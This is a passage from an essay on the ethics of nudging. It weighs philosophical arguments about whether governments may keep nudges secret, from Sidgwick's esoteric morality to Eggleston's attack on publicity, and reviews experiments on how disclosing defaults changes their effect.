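- The government publishes a register of the nudges it uses and their goals, much as it publishes its laws.
- The public debates those goals and can reject them.
- Enough experts and interested citizens keep watch in each field to raise the alarm.

An applicant who disliked the donor default could look it up and learn how to avoid it, while someone who was happy to donate could ignore it. Ivanković and Engelen count this as an advantage, because attention is limited and a nudge towards something people already want saves them effort.

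They rely partly on work by the philosopher Yashar Saghai, who argues that people with strong and settled preferences tend to notice when something is pushing them against those preferences. This is less reassuring about people who have not made up their minds, whom a nudge may influence most. The scheme also mostly burdens dissenters, who have to consult the register while everyone else can ignore it. Ivanković and Engelen reply that no layout suits everyone equally, and that governments should keep to nudges whose goals most people share. That would reduce the burden, but the rest would still fall on the minority whom Bovens wanted to protect.

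Ivanković and Engelen conclude that in a watchful society, being able to unmask each nudge comes close to knowing about the general types in use. This is surprising, since Bovens asked for more than this type transparency because it could not rule out subliminal carrots, which a government could also list on a register. Ivanković and Engelen exclude the carrots on a separate ground. They hold that disclosure makes a hidden nudge permissible only if people can then resist it, and viewers who know about the carrots still cannot. Their case therefore depends on a link between openness and resistance, which many other writers also assume.

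### Does resisting a nudge require noticing it?

De Marco and Douglas set out the usual argument for that link in three premises:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A chooser can easily resist a nudge only if she can easily become aware of it.
3. She can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent.

It follows that a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff describe part of the debate in nearly these words, and Saghai includes the second premise in his account of resistance. For him, someone can easily resist an influence if she can, without much effort, notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it produces.

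The third premise is close to a truism if "transparent" means that choosers can easily find out about the nudge, but it fails if the word means only hypothetical disclosure, from which diners learn nothing. De Marco and Douglas mainly object to the second premise.

De Marco and Douglas imagine Giovanni, a chief executive who wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria. He has the snacks placed at eye level without telling the staff. Jacob, an employee, has avoided such food for years because he wants an athlete's body, so he looks for something healthier and takes that. According to De Marco and Douglas, Jacob has easily resisted the nudge, although he has no idea that the placement might affect anyone or that Giovanni planned it.

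One might object that Jacob resisted nothing, since the snacks never tempted him. So De Marco and Douglas add Liliana, who is on a diet and is tempted by the food at eye level. She reminds herself why she is dieting and how one exception leads to another, then leaves the snack and pays for her meal. She knows no more about Giovanni's plan than Jacob does. A critic might say that resistance was not easy for her because it took effort. But if her effort rules out her case, and Jacob's case is ruled out because he made none, it is unclear what would count as easy resistance.

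A better objection is that Jacob and Liliana resisted temptation, not the nudge. De Marco and Douglas consider two versions. On the first, resisting a nudge means undoing its effect on one's desires as well as acting against them. They reply with a changed example in which Liliana pictures the chocolate pudding as mud and her craving fades. She has then undone the nudge's effect without knowing about the nudge.

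On the second version, people resist a nudge only if they *intend* to act against it, which they cannot do without knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas agree that this is one way to resist, but deny that it is the only way. They also argue that resistance in this narrow sense matters little morally. In a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, a diner who has thought about what to eat and wants the pudding might reach down and take it, barely affected by the layout. If resistance required an intention to defy the nudge, she could not easily resist it, and the first premise would condemn the layout on her account, which is hard to believe.

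The reply refutes the second premise as a general rule. However, Jacob and Liliana both arrived with a firm aim that opposed the nudge, and a patient deciding about surgery may have no such aim. If the operation seems attractive to her because of the doctor's wording, she has no contrary wish to act on, and learning about the wording might be her only protection. De Marco and Douglas also argue only that people do not need the effect facts and the nudger facts. Their argument does not justify hiding the donor question, because an applicant who never sees it cannot intentionally tick the box.

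A weaker claim is that openness *tends* to make nudges easier to resist. De Marco and Douglas doubt this too, partly because many experiments have found that disclosure leaves a nudge's effect unchanged. They add that disclosure could even have the opposite effect. If an employer explains why it enrols staff in a pension by default, employees may think it over and decide that the scheme is good, or they may take the explanation as a credible recommendation. De Marco and Douglas say that this could make opting out harder. It would be more accurate to say that these employees can still opt out but no longer want to.

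De Marco and Douglas's examples also bear on Bovens's puzzle. A viewer who dislikes carrots could watch the programme and then eat crisps, and by their standard he would have resisted the images as easily as Jacob resisted the snacks. Most people would still object to the broadcast, so what is wrong with it cannot be only that viewers are unable to resist.

### Openness and control

De Marco and Douglas say there may be other reasons for openness, though they suspect their argument also counts against the view that hidden nudges always diminish autonomy. Bovens's worry about the blank cheque does not depend on how easily people can resist a nudge, and Schmidt develops a similar concern into a theory of who controls the nudgers.

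Schmidt takes the idea of *alien control* from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone is under alien control if others have power to influence her life and she does not control that power, even if they never use it. Pettit gives an example of someone who accepts interference without being under alien control. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on the understanding that he can have it back at a day's notice. The partner interferes with what he eats, but only on terms he has set. Critics of nudging say that citizens lack this kind of control over their governments because they cannot see how they are being influenced.

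Schmidt replies that nudges are no more obscure than many other policies. Few car buyers could name the safety rules that shaped their car, and European shoppers rarely know how farm subsidies affect the choice of vegetables. People can still find out with some effort, and a default is usually easier to understand than a farm subsidy. He concedes that framing may be harder to spot, but he does not discuss the possibility that some nudges, unlike car safety rules, depend on people's inattention. His reply is therefore a good answer to the charge that citizens cannot control nudging, but a less complete answer to Hausman and Welch's concern about a person's control over her own deliberation.

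Schmidt argues that to control nudges, citizens need openness but also elections, courts, regulators and campaigning groups that can challenge a nudge before and after it takes effect. They do not have to supervise every default themselves, just as a rider who leaves the reins loose is still in control if she would pull them when the horse turned the wrong way.

Companies mostly escape these checks. Schmidt therefore argues that people who worry about alien control should often want more public nudging, as long as it is open and democratic. A government could require internet firms to make strict privacy settings the default, or counter flattering food packaging with traffic-light labels.

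The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have a related complaint, which is that nudging "doesn't have much in the way of feedback", rather than that it is coercive (Farrell 2011, *Nudge and Democracy*). Officials who nudge people without their knowledge are unlikely to hear from them when the nudge is a mistake.

The same is true in Giovanni's cafeteria. Jacob can avoid the snacks without knowing about the plan, but he cannot complain about it, even on behalf of colleagues who keep buying them. An announcement to the staff would be enough for that purpose, without a sign on the shelf, provided that the staff had some way to make Giovanni change the layout.

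## The view that some nudges may rightly stay undisclosed

An announcement in the cafeteria might reduce Giovanni's snack sales, but it would do his staff no harm. It is harder to insist on openness when a nudge does a great deal of good and would stop working if people knew about it. Suppose a health service writes to older people every autumn about flu vaccination and truthfully tells them that the clinic has reserved a dose for them. Officials include this sentence because they believe people are more willing to collect something that already feels like theirs. Suppose also that the sentence prevents a hundred deaths a year, but that explaining the tactic in the letter would reduce attendance to what a plain letter achieves. Perhaps no real nudge is quite like this, but anyone who thinks officials must always disclose their nudges has to accept that they must disclose this one too.

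The political scientist Peter John generally favours telling people about nudges, but in *The ethics of self-aware behavioural public policies* (2023) he also collects reasons for thinking that awareness is not always better. Someone who sees a stranger fall into the sea may do more good by jumping in at once than by stopping to weigh the pros and cons. An invitation to reflect can also mislead, as when a doctor tells a patient that the choice among three treatments is entirely his but describes them so that he picks the one she prefers. These examples show that awareness can be worth little, but a defender of the flu letter needs a stronger argument to show that an official may keep quiet when people would want to know.

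### Sidgwick on lying and celibacy

As a utilitarian, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he asked when a utilitarian may break a rule that is generally useful for people to follow.

Some exceptions could become part of the rule. Sidgwick's example is a voter who lies when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. An old objection to such permissions is that nobody would believe the lies once everyone knew they were allowed, so the rule would be "suicidal". Sidgwick answered that a loss of confidence is not always an evil. If people stop believing what voters say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret, so this exception can be public.

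Other exceptions are harmless only while few people use them, just as a bridge that would break under a marching army can safely carry a single traveller. Sidgwick thought we could openly allow anyone to be celibate, even though the human race would die out if everyone were, because most people want to marry and would still want to after hearing that they need not. Lying is different because people are honest partly out of a belief that they ought to be, and Sidgwick expected that belief to "decay and vanish" if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like. So if a particular lie is right only because other people remain truthful, the liar should not advertise it.

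The same contrast applies to nudges. A default that works because opting out is a chore resembles celibacy, since opting out is still a chore for people who know about the default. The flu letter, as described, resembles lying, since officials rely on something that publicity would destroy. Until somebody has found out which of the two a nudge resembles, Sidgwick's reasoning therefore doesn't justify hiding it.

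Sidgwick concluded that an act that would be wrong if done openly may be right "if it can be done with comparative secrecy". He knew that most people believe secrecy cannot make a bad act good. He thought this belief useful, because social disapproval restrains wrongdoing only when the wrongdoing comes to light, and people are already inclined to hide what they do wrong. He therefore added that his doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric", known only to a few people. Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

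However, Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that a secret exception would do no harm, and that concealment usually damages the habit of telling the truth. He wrote that these paradoxes would disappear in a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians.

### Deserters, surgeons and donations

The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have defended Sidgwick's position in full. Their *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the Polish version of a 2010 paper, is about consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their results. In the English original, quoted in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, they call esoteric morality "a necessary part of a consequentialist theory".

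In one of their cases, a soldier with two small children has deserted and faces life imprisonment. Only the general and one or two people he trusts know about the desertion. The general gives the soldier duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If the army learned that fathers could desert unpunished, it would fight less well, so the general's mercy is right only as long as it stays secret.

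Their case about charity is closer to nudging. Suppose that well-off people ought to give away everything they can spare, but that few would respond to such an appeal, others would become cynical about ethics, and an appeal for 10 per cent of income would raise more. A consequentialist should then ask the public for 10 per cent, give more herself, and privately tell a friend who could live up to a higher standard that he should give more too. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) offer some support for the factual assumption in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, citing field research by Jen Shang and Rachel Croson which indicates that naming a demanding level of giving as the norm can put donors off and lower the total.

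They also accept what their view implies in the most notorious case against it. A surgeon could kill one patient on the operating table, without anyone suspecting, and use his organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that a consequentialist must call this right if the secrecy is perfect and success will not tempt the surgeon to try it again in riskier circumstances. But real surgeons can never be sure of those conditions, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer think it is probably better to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider killing a patient who wants to live. The same reservation applies to the flu letter. It is easy to justify when the example stipulates its benefits and the effect of disclosure, but a real official would have to estimate both.

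### Eggleston's attack on the publicity condition

Some philosophers would stop this reasoning at the start by making publicity part of what morality is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that whether an act can be right only in secret is a moral question, so a definition cannot answer it. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, develops the point into a general attack. He distinguishes three versions of the condition, each a test for moral theories:

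- The *ban on self-effacing theories* rejects a theory if circumstances could arise in which it required everyone not to believe it.
- The *ban on esoteric theories* rejects a theory if it could ever require even some people not to believe it.
- *Rawls's publicity condition* also requires that people be able to acknowledge the theory openly to one another.

Eggleston argues against the ban on self-effacing theories because it rules out the fewest theories and is therefore the easiest version to defend. If it fails, the stricter versions fail too.

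He argues first that the ban begs the question. People cannot choose to stop believing a theory the way they can choose not to steal a bicycle. So a theory can require disbelief only by requiring acts that bring it about, such as changing what schools teach. The ban therefore limits which acts a theory may demand. A consequentialist judges every act by its results, including acts of teaching or hiding a moral theory, but the ban exempts those acts from that standard without giving a reason that a consequentialist has to accept.

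Eggleston also argues that the ban is far too demanding. Some theories, including ordinary morality, tell people to prevent a disaster when they can do so with little sacrifice. Such a theory would require this even if the only way to prevent the disaster would also make everyone stop believing the theory, so it fails the test. Kant's theory fails too, because it forbids lying even when the only alternative would lead all rational beings to abandon his ethics. Only a theory that puts people's continued belief in it above everything else, including not killing innocent people, is sure to pass, and Eggleston finds such a theory unreasonable.

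He admits that these situations are unlikely, but the ban concerns what *could* happen, so their mere possibility is enough. He also allows that a condition limited to the actual world might still be useful for comparing theories by how public they can be, given human psychology as it is.

That concession matters for nudging, because demands for disclosure concern actual governments. Thaler and Sunstein's principle is also a test for policies, while the conditions Eggleston attacks are tests for whole moral theories. Someone could reject all of those conditions and still want the health service to explain its letters. Thaler and Sunstein also argue for their principle, from embarrassment and respect, rather than simply asserting it. The objection to giving openness absolute priority does apply to nudges, however. An official who would never hide a nudge, however many people died as a result,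 would be ranking openness above everything else, as Eggleston's unreasonable theories do with their own survival. Hausman and Welch's demand does not go that far, since they can accept some loss of effectiveness without having to accept a loss of any size.

### What exactly stays secret

The health service could keep quiet about its reason for the sentence in a particular letter, its policy of wording letters this way, or the principle that a government may sometimes steer people without telling them.

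Leaving the particular letter unexplained is the easiest omission to defend. The health service could describe its methods in a public register and still send letters without an explanatory note, much as the police can publish a policy of unannounced raids. Many people who call for publicity would accept this, including Ivanković and Engelen, who proposed such a register. John also mentions the possibility, taken from Thaler and Sunstein, of informing people after a nudge. This would suit a single campaign better than an annual one, because an explanation after this year's letter also comes before next year's.

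Hiding the policy is harder to justify. Officials would have to show that the register would stop the letter from working, perhaps because newspapers would report the trick every autumn. Even then, they could tell a committee of legislators in confidence, so that someone outside the office could object. A ministry that told nobody would also need a reason for avoiding the committee, and the hundred deaths are not a reason for that.

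Officials would seldom gain anything by hiding the principle. A government could admit that it does not always explain its wording and still not reveal which sentence has the effect. If it hid the practice itself, citizens could not debate whether to allow it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended the principle openly in a philosophy journal, conceded that doing so was something of a paradox, and told readers who felt reluctant to agree that their reluctance was a good thing.

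### Replies from respect, power and discovery

Followers of Kant object to secrecy because they think an official must be able to justify a policy face to face to each person it affects. Eggleston accepts that this objection has force when the secret concerns morality itself, since nobody can justify to a woman the act of deceiving her about right and wrong. The flu letter is a milder case. It contains no falsehood, and an official could later explain it to a recipient, who might well be grateful. But the official could not have explained it before she decided, when the explanation could have affected her choice. If she had phoned to ask about the sentence and the office had denied using any tactic, the truth of the letter would no longer be a defence.

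Eggleston answers that strict Kantians may accept the deaths as a consequence of their principles. He is writing for people who find publicity appealing and have not noticed the harm it could cause.

The worry about power comes from the republican tradition in philosophy, to which Pettit's idea of alien control belongs. Republicans care whether anything forces officials to follow the interests of the people they steer. Eggleston replies that republicans need not object to a secret that serves everyone's common interests, as some might. But even if the flu letter serves the recipients' interests, nothing forces the office to keep serving them if nobody outside the office knows about it. His reply works better for a secret that an independent committee can examine.

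Defenders of esoteric morality take the danger seriously. De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss Bernard Williams's charge of "Government House utilitarianism", which compares its practitioners to colonial administrators who decide among themselves what is good for the local people. They agree that such administrators will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best, because they never hear from anyone who would disagree. Sidgwick observed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for its own members, it has usually been for "the convenience of individuals" rather than the good of the community.

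Secrets also come out. Suppose the flu letter has a one-in-five chance of exposure each year. On average it would then run for five years and prevent 500 deaths. If the scandal led people to ignore the health service's letters, including the plain ones, and more than 500 died as a result, the secrecy would have done more harm than good. Officials might be able to use trials to estimate the benefit, but they would have little idea how much trust they could lose, and they would have a motive to underestimate it.

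Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, quotes de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view that someone who rightly breaks a rule in secret should, at least in some cases, "encounter a hostile public reaction" if the breach becomes known. Otherwise people would conclude that the rule no longer held. On this view, an official might be right to keep a nudge secret, and the public might also be right to condemn her for it. Hooker thinks this conflicts with the ordinary belief that blame depends on whether a person's conduct deserves it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply, consistently with their view, that blaming is an act like any other, to be judged by its results, and that our instincts about blame evolved without regard to long-run consequences.

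### Whether openness matters in itself

Much of this dispute is about facts. Experiments can show whether explaining a nudge weakens it and how people react when they learn about one afterwards. It is harder to find out whether secrecy leads governments to adopt worse policies, because the secret policies that come to light may not be typical of the rest.

But suppose nobody ever discovered the nudge in the flu letter, the officials were honest and right, and every recipient was better off. Sidgwick would see nothing to regret, while someone who thinks a government owes people an explanation of how it influences them would say it had still wronged the recipients. No experiment could show which view was right.

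Utilitarians themselves disagree about whether an undiscovered secret can do harm. Sidgwick held that only conscious experiences have ultimate value, so a secret that affects nobody's experience does no harm in itself. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that some utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences, and if someone wants her friends to be honest with her, their dishonesty frustrates that preference even if she never learns of it. On that view, the letter harms recipients who would have wanted to know its secret, even if they never discover it. A survey could show how many recipients would have wanted to know, but not whether a frustrated preference makes someone's life worse when she is unaware of it.

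In practice, the two sides need to settle this only where disclosure makes a nudge less effective. If the letter worked just as well with the explanation printed on it, a utilitarian would have no reason to keep the explanation secret, and the risk of exposure would still be a reason not to.

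## What happens when people are told about a default

Psychologists and economists have often tested whether a default still works once people know about it. In most of these experiments, the default kept much or all of its effect. Disclosure removed most of the effect in one experiment and made the default work better in several others. Knowing why people keep defaults helps explain these differences.

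### Why people keep defaults

Defaults work partly because of inertia. Opting out takes effort, even if only to find a box and decide what to do about it, and someone who hasn't noticed the default won't opt out at all. Disclosure may overcome this inertia by telling people that there is a decision to make. But it doesn't make opting out any easier, so a default might still be effective after disclosure if opting out requires a long and tedious form.

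People may also treat a default as advice, or an *implied recommendation*. Paunov's doctoral thesis, *Transparent defaulting* (2020), describes studies by Craig McKenzie and colleagues in which participants recognised that the experimenters wanted them to take the preselected option and tended to take it. If defaults work this way, disclosure could strengthen their effect, as De Marco and Douglas suggested for pensions. It could also weaken the effect if people learn that whoever set the default stands to gain.

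A default can also serve as a *reference point*, the option against which people measure the others, so what they would give up by leaving it seems larger than what they would gain. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) draws on *query theory*, which holds that people consider reasons to keep the default before reasons to switch, and give more weight to the reasons they think of first. The paper compares this to a visual illusion, which doesn't go away when someone explains it. Disclosure should therefore have little effect on a default that works this way.

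Officials worry most about a prediction from the theory of *reactance*, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. Reactance is the resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is under threat. A person who learns that someone has set a default to steer her may opt out to prove that she can, even if the default option suits her. Reactance could therefore make a disclosed default do worse than no default, which would be a larger loss than Bovens expected.

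All of these things can happen at once to different people. If an experiment finds that disclosure made no difference on average, disclosure may have influenced no one, or it may have made some people more likely to keep the default and others less likely.

### Telling people before or after they choose

An *advance directive* is a document in which people record the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked unpaid volunteers to complete a hypothetical one online. The volunteers were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, with an average age of about 50. The article reports 758 participants in one place and 1,027 in another.

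On the form, participants first chose a general goal for their doctors, either to keep them alive as long as possible, even with more pain, or to relieve their suffering, even if they died sooner. They could also leave the goal to others. The form then listed five treatments: cardiopulmonary resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a mechanical ventilator. Participants could accept or decline each one, or leave the decision to a relative or someone else they had named. The researchers randomly gave each person a form with either the comfort answers or the life-prolonging answers already ticked. Anyone who disagreed had to tick another answer and initial it.

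The researchers also randomly assigned people to read a disclosure about the defaults either before they saw the form or after they completed it. The disclosure defined defaults as "decisions that go into effect if people don't take actions to do something different", and explained that the study had two groups whose forms had opposite defaults. Everyone then filled in the directive again, with no options ticked in advance. Those who read the disclosure late served as the comparison group because they had made their first choices without a warning.

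The default hardly affected which general goals participants chose. On the first form, between 78 and 82 per cent of each group chose comfort, whatever the default and whether or not they had read the warning. In an earlier study, defaults had a large effect on this question when seriously ill patients completed real directives, so Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their own highly educated volunteers already had firm views. This result provides little evidence about disclosure, because there was no default effect for the warning to remove.

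The defaults did influence the choices about specific treatments. The table gives the percentage choosing comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| Group and form | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told, first form | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| Told beforehand, first form | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Told after the first form, second form | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |
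| Told beforehand, second form | 53.8 | 45.4 | 8.4 |

With a warning, the default shifted choices by about 10 points instead of 17. The results for individual treatments were all in the expected direction, but only the one for dialysis was statistically significant. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can be open with "little diminution" in a default's impact. That seems generous, since the effect was about 40 per cent smaller among people who knew about the default. Still, the loss was smaller than Bovens's phrase about nudges working best in the dark would suggest. Kant's test does not settle cases of partial loss like this one.

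People who had read the warning also left the treatment decisions to someone else less often, in about 22 per cent of answers compared with about 28 per cent without the warning. Perhaps the disclosure prompted some participants to make up their own minds, as one would expect if it reduces inertia.

The disclosure was unusual, however, because participants knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to take their own as advice. Loewenstein and colleagues think a disclosed default would have a stronger effect if people learned that policymakers had chosen it because they thought it was best. But the effect might instead be weaker, because people have more reason to resent an official's plan for them than a random assignment.

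On the second form, everyone had to answer every question again and nothing was preselected, so the 11-point difference cannot come from people leaving a preselected answer in place. It measures how much of the first default's effect remained after people had learned about it. The default may have led them to think of reasons for the preselected treatments, and those reasons may have stayed with them. They may also have repeated their earlier answers to save effort or to be consistent. If they wanted to be consistent, much of the lasting effect may have arisen because the experimenters asked the same questions twice in one sitting.

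The second form had no default, so it doesn't measure how well a default works while people know about it. It also doesn't show what would happen if officials disclosed a default afterwards, a possibility that John raises. If officials sent a letter explaining last month's default, the original choice would stand unless the recipient acted, so inertia would favour the default a second time. In that respect, the experiment probably underestimates how many people would stick with their original choice.

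### Knowing about a default without correcting for it

Steffel and colleagues gave people a fuller explanation. In one of their seven experiments, 363 students imagined joining a social network and decided which of four kinds of personal information to share with each of five kinds of recipient. Students in the opt-out group who received a disclosure read that people agree to more requests in an opt-out format and that the network had chosen this format so that "you are 'nudged' toward agreeing to share your information with others". Students shared 6.4 of the 20 possible items when sharing was the default and 4.8 when it was not, and the disclosure made no detectable difference to that gap.

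Two experiments used real choices. In one, online workers could complete up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. They completed an average of 9.6 surveys in total when the extra ones were the default and 7.0 when they had to add them, and disclosure again made no detectable difference. In the other, researchers gave away hot chocolate at a university. Without a sign explaining the default, everyone took whipped cream when it was the default and 6 per cent took it when they had to ask. With the sign, the figures were 90 and 2 per cent. Almost everyone kept the default in every condition, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate effect of disclosure.

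In one experiment, 779 people imagined renting a flat with 14 optional upgrades. Some saw environmentally friendly upgrades, such as solar-powered outdoor lighting, while others saw luxury ones, such as brushed-copper taps. For some tenants, the rent included every upgrade and they got a discount for each one they dropped. The rest paid extra for each one they added. Tenants chose 8.8 upgrades on average when they were included by default and 4.5 when they were not, and the difference was much the same with a disclosure.

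But people chose fewer luxury upgrades with the disclosure, 4.9 on average compared with 6.1 without it. The number of green upgrades stayed about the same. The default effect was technically intact, because it is the difference between the two formats and luxury upgrades fell in both. A landlord who made luxury upgrades the default and explained why would have sold fewer of them than if he had said nothing.

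The choice of comparison affects how to read the whole literature. A researcher asking whether defaults still influence people after disclosure will compare one disclosed default with another, or with no default. An official considering whether to disclose an existing default wants to know how many people would choose the option afterwards, compared with now. In the luxury flat case, the researcher would find the default's influence unchanged, while the official would find that fewer people chose the option.

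Higher rent alone cannot explain why only the luxury upgrades became less popular, because the messages mentioned it for both kinds. A separate group of participants judged that the green upgrades benefited society far more and that the luxury ones were slightly better for the landlord's business. Learning what the landlord wanted seems to have put tenants off when they thought he was the one who would gain. In a follow-up experiment, the upgrades were always green and the landlord said he wanted either to help the environment or to get a tax break. Tenants chose fewer upgrades if he wanted the tax break, 7.9 compared with 8.9. The default still roughly doubled the number they chose, and it made no difference whether he explained the default before or after they decided.

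Steffel and colleagues concluded that people don't correct for a default because they don't know how, even if they want to. They tested this by asking tenants who had read the disclosure to write a short note on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. The gap between the two formats fell from 4.4 upgrades to 2.4. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing did not narrow the gap. In a final experiment, tenants who wrote their notes before choosing gave somewhat more balanced reasons than those who wrote them afterwards, but the difference was only marginally significant. The results support the reference-point explanation, at least for choices like these.

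If the point of disclosure is to keep officials honest, it is good news that a default can still work after people are told about it. But Hausman and Welch also wanted to protect people's control over their own choosing. If tenants knew about the default and still could not correct for it, disclosure did not restore that control. Some people keep a disclosed default because they are happy with it, and the number who keep it doesn't distinguish them from people who could not correct for it. The exercise of writing down reasons suggests that at least some tenants would have chosen differently after considering both versions.

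### Donations and resistance

Most of the tenants and patients in these experiments were imagining their situation, and people may care more about being steered when it costs them money. In June 2016, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would give to a climate fund, letting them keep the rest (*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*). The fund used the donations to buy and retire real EU permits to emit carbon dioxide.

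Students in the control group typed an amount into an empty box. The others saw a button for giving €8 and another that let them choose a different amount on the next screen. Some of them also saw one of three messages. In the first, they read "Please consider that the preselected default value might have an influence on your decision." In the second, they read that the default "is meant to encourage higher contributions for the climate protection fund". The third combined the two. The following figures come from the working paper that preceded the 2018 journal article.

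| What students saw | Average donation | Gave something | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 47% | 0% |
| Default without a message | €3.24 | 74% | 20% |
| Default and its influence | €2.49 | 67% | 7% |
| Default and its purpose | €2.92 | 72% | 15% |
| Default, influence and purpose | €2.85 | 66% | 17% |

The four groups that saw the default did not differ significantly in how much they gave. Bruns and colleagues concluded that defaults can be transparent and effective, but they were less sure about the message that mentioned only the default's influence. Students who saw that message were the only default group that did not give significantly more than the control group at the usual 5 per cent level.

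The experiment found no statistically significant difference, but with only about 40 students in each group, it could easily have missed a sizeable drop in donations. Students who saw the influence message gave an average of 75 cents less than those given the default alone, a drop of about half the default effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the averages and their spread, runs from a loss of about €2, which would more than cancel the default effect, to a gain of about 50 cents.

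Bruns and colleagues had expected the influence message to provoke reactance. After the donation they asked students whether the default had felt manipulative or threatening to their freedom, and whether it had made them angry. They also used a 14-item questionnaire to measure how prone each student was to reactance in general. The messages did not make students feel more threatened or angry, and they found no evidence that students prone to reactance responded to the messages differently. The caution about sample size applies here too, especially to the comparison of more and less reactant students.

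A larger donation experiment found that disclosure substantially weakened a default. Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?*, recruited 1,098 people online and offered them an extra 50 cents, which they could keep or give to the children's charity UNICEF. For some of them, "yes" and the full amount were already selected. Without any default, 46 per cent gave something. The default raised this to 61.7 per cent, but only 50.1 per cent gave when a disclosure accompanied it. Disclosure therefore reduced the default's effect from about 16 percentage points to about 4, and the remaining increase was not statistically significant.

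The evidence for the loss is moderately strong. Gråd and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025 for the effect of the disclosure, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would put it at the conventional threshold of 0.05. But they registered their main analyses in advance, and their comparison involved more than 300 people, well over three times as many as any two-group comparison in the Rotterdam experiment. Their result deserves at least as much weight as the earlier findings of no difference.

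They think disclosure mattered because an ordinary default is harder to recognise as an attempt to influence people than the other nudges they tried, so people had more to learn from the message. The content of the message may also have mattered. It pointed out the preselected choice and described changing defaults as a method that is "frequently used by companies and organizations to promote certain behavior". It added that the method has a large impact on decisions about organ donation, insurance and food, but it didn't explain why this particular default was a good idea.

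Inertia fits the drop in donations better than reactance does. With only 50 cents at stake, some people may have left "yes" selected without much thought, then reconsidered when the message drew their attention to it. Reactance is a less obvious explanation because about half of the people who saw the default already thought it was an attempt to manipulate them, and the disclosure barely changed that share. Donations also fell towards the control group's level but not below it, whereas strong reactance could have pushed them lower.

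Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, suspected that average results might hide different reactions in people who decide quickly and people who take their time. In their online experiment, 623 participants divided €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation. One in ten had their decision carried out with real money. One group had a default of giving everything, another had a default of giving nothing, and a third had no default. Two further groups saw the give-everything default with a message that the amount was "pre-selected so as to achieve maximal donations", printed in ordinary type for one group and bold for the other.

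People gave €4.27 on average with the undisclosed give-everything default, and €4.89 or €4.92 with the message. Neither increase was significant. Participants without a default gave €4.13, so the undisclosed default had hardly raised donations. An experiment like this can show whether a message adds to a default's effect, but it provides little evidence about whether the message would eliminate the effect of a default that works.

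Schütze and colleagues then split each group at its median decision time. Among the slower half, 13 per cent gave everything when the default had no message, 30 per cent when it had the plain message and 29 per cent when it had the bold one. In all three groups, about a quarter of the faster half gave everything. This would make sense if slower participants read the message and accepted it as a recommendation, while faster ones hardly took it in.

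They also found signs of reactance, which had not appeared in the Rotterdam experiment. The longer people prone to reactance took to decide, the more likely they were to abandon the give-everything default. This happened whether or not they saw a message, so it shows that some people resist defaults but not that disclosure provokes the resistance. There was some evidence that disclosure does provoke it, because among participants who took longer to decide, the bold message raised donations less for those prone to reactance. The 2025 journal version of *Nudging*, by Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt, reports the same overall pattern.

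These findings are only suggestive. Schütze and colleagues randomly assigned the messages but not how long people took to decide, and people who deliberate may differ from others in many ways. The message also took time to read, and participants who saw it spent an average of 33 or 37 seconds on their decision, compared with 29 seconds for those who saw the same default without it. The slower half of one group may therefore contain different sorts of people from the slower half of another.

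### Who explains the default, and what they explain

Yavor Paunov, Michaela Wänke and Tobias Vogel found the largest benefits of disclosure in a series of experiments that form the basis of Paunov's thesis. They expected disclosure to help because they see a default as a kind of communication. On this view, a chooser who sees a preselected option has to work out who selected it and what they want from her. If the choice architect explains, the chooser no longer has to guess, and she may trust the architect more for being frank.

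In their first two experiments, participants imagined logging in to a new degree programme and finding some of their optional courses already selected. For one group, the university administration admitted that it had preselected the courses to make sure students chose them, and explained that people tend to stay with preselected options. A second group imagined remembering the same facts about defaults from an article and working out the university's intention for themselves. A third group saw only the default. Participants were more likely to keep the courses when the university explained what it had done, but not when they imagined remembering the article.

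People who are fully aware of a default can still respond differently depending on how they found out about it. Paunov argues that the benefit comes from whoever set the default revealing their intentions, not from awareness itself, and he reports that people who had to work it out for themselves could feel deceived.

In the third experiment, which used actual choices, the default more than doubled the number of people choosing a particular option, and adding the disclosure quadrupled it. Across the series, disclosed defaults were almost twice as effective as undisclosed ones. In experiments that asked participants to commit their time to a study, explaining the reason for the default almost tripled compliance.

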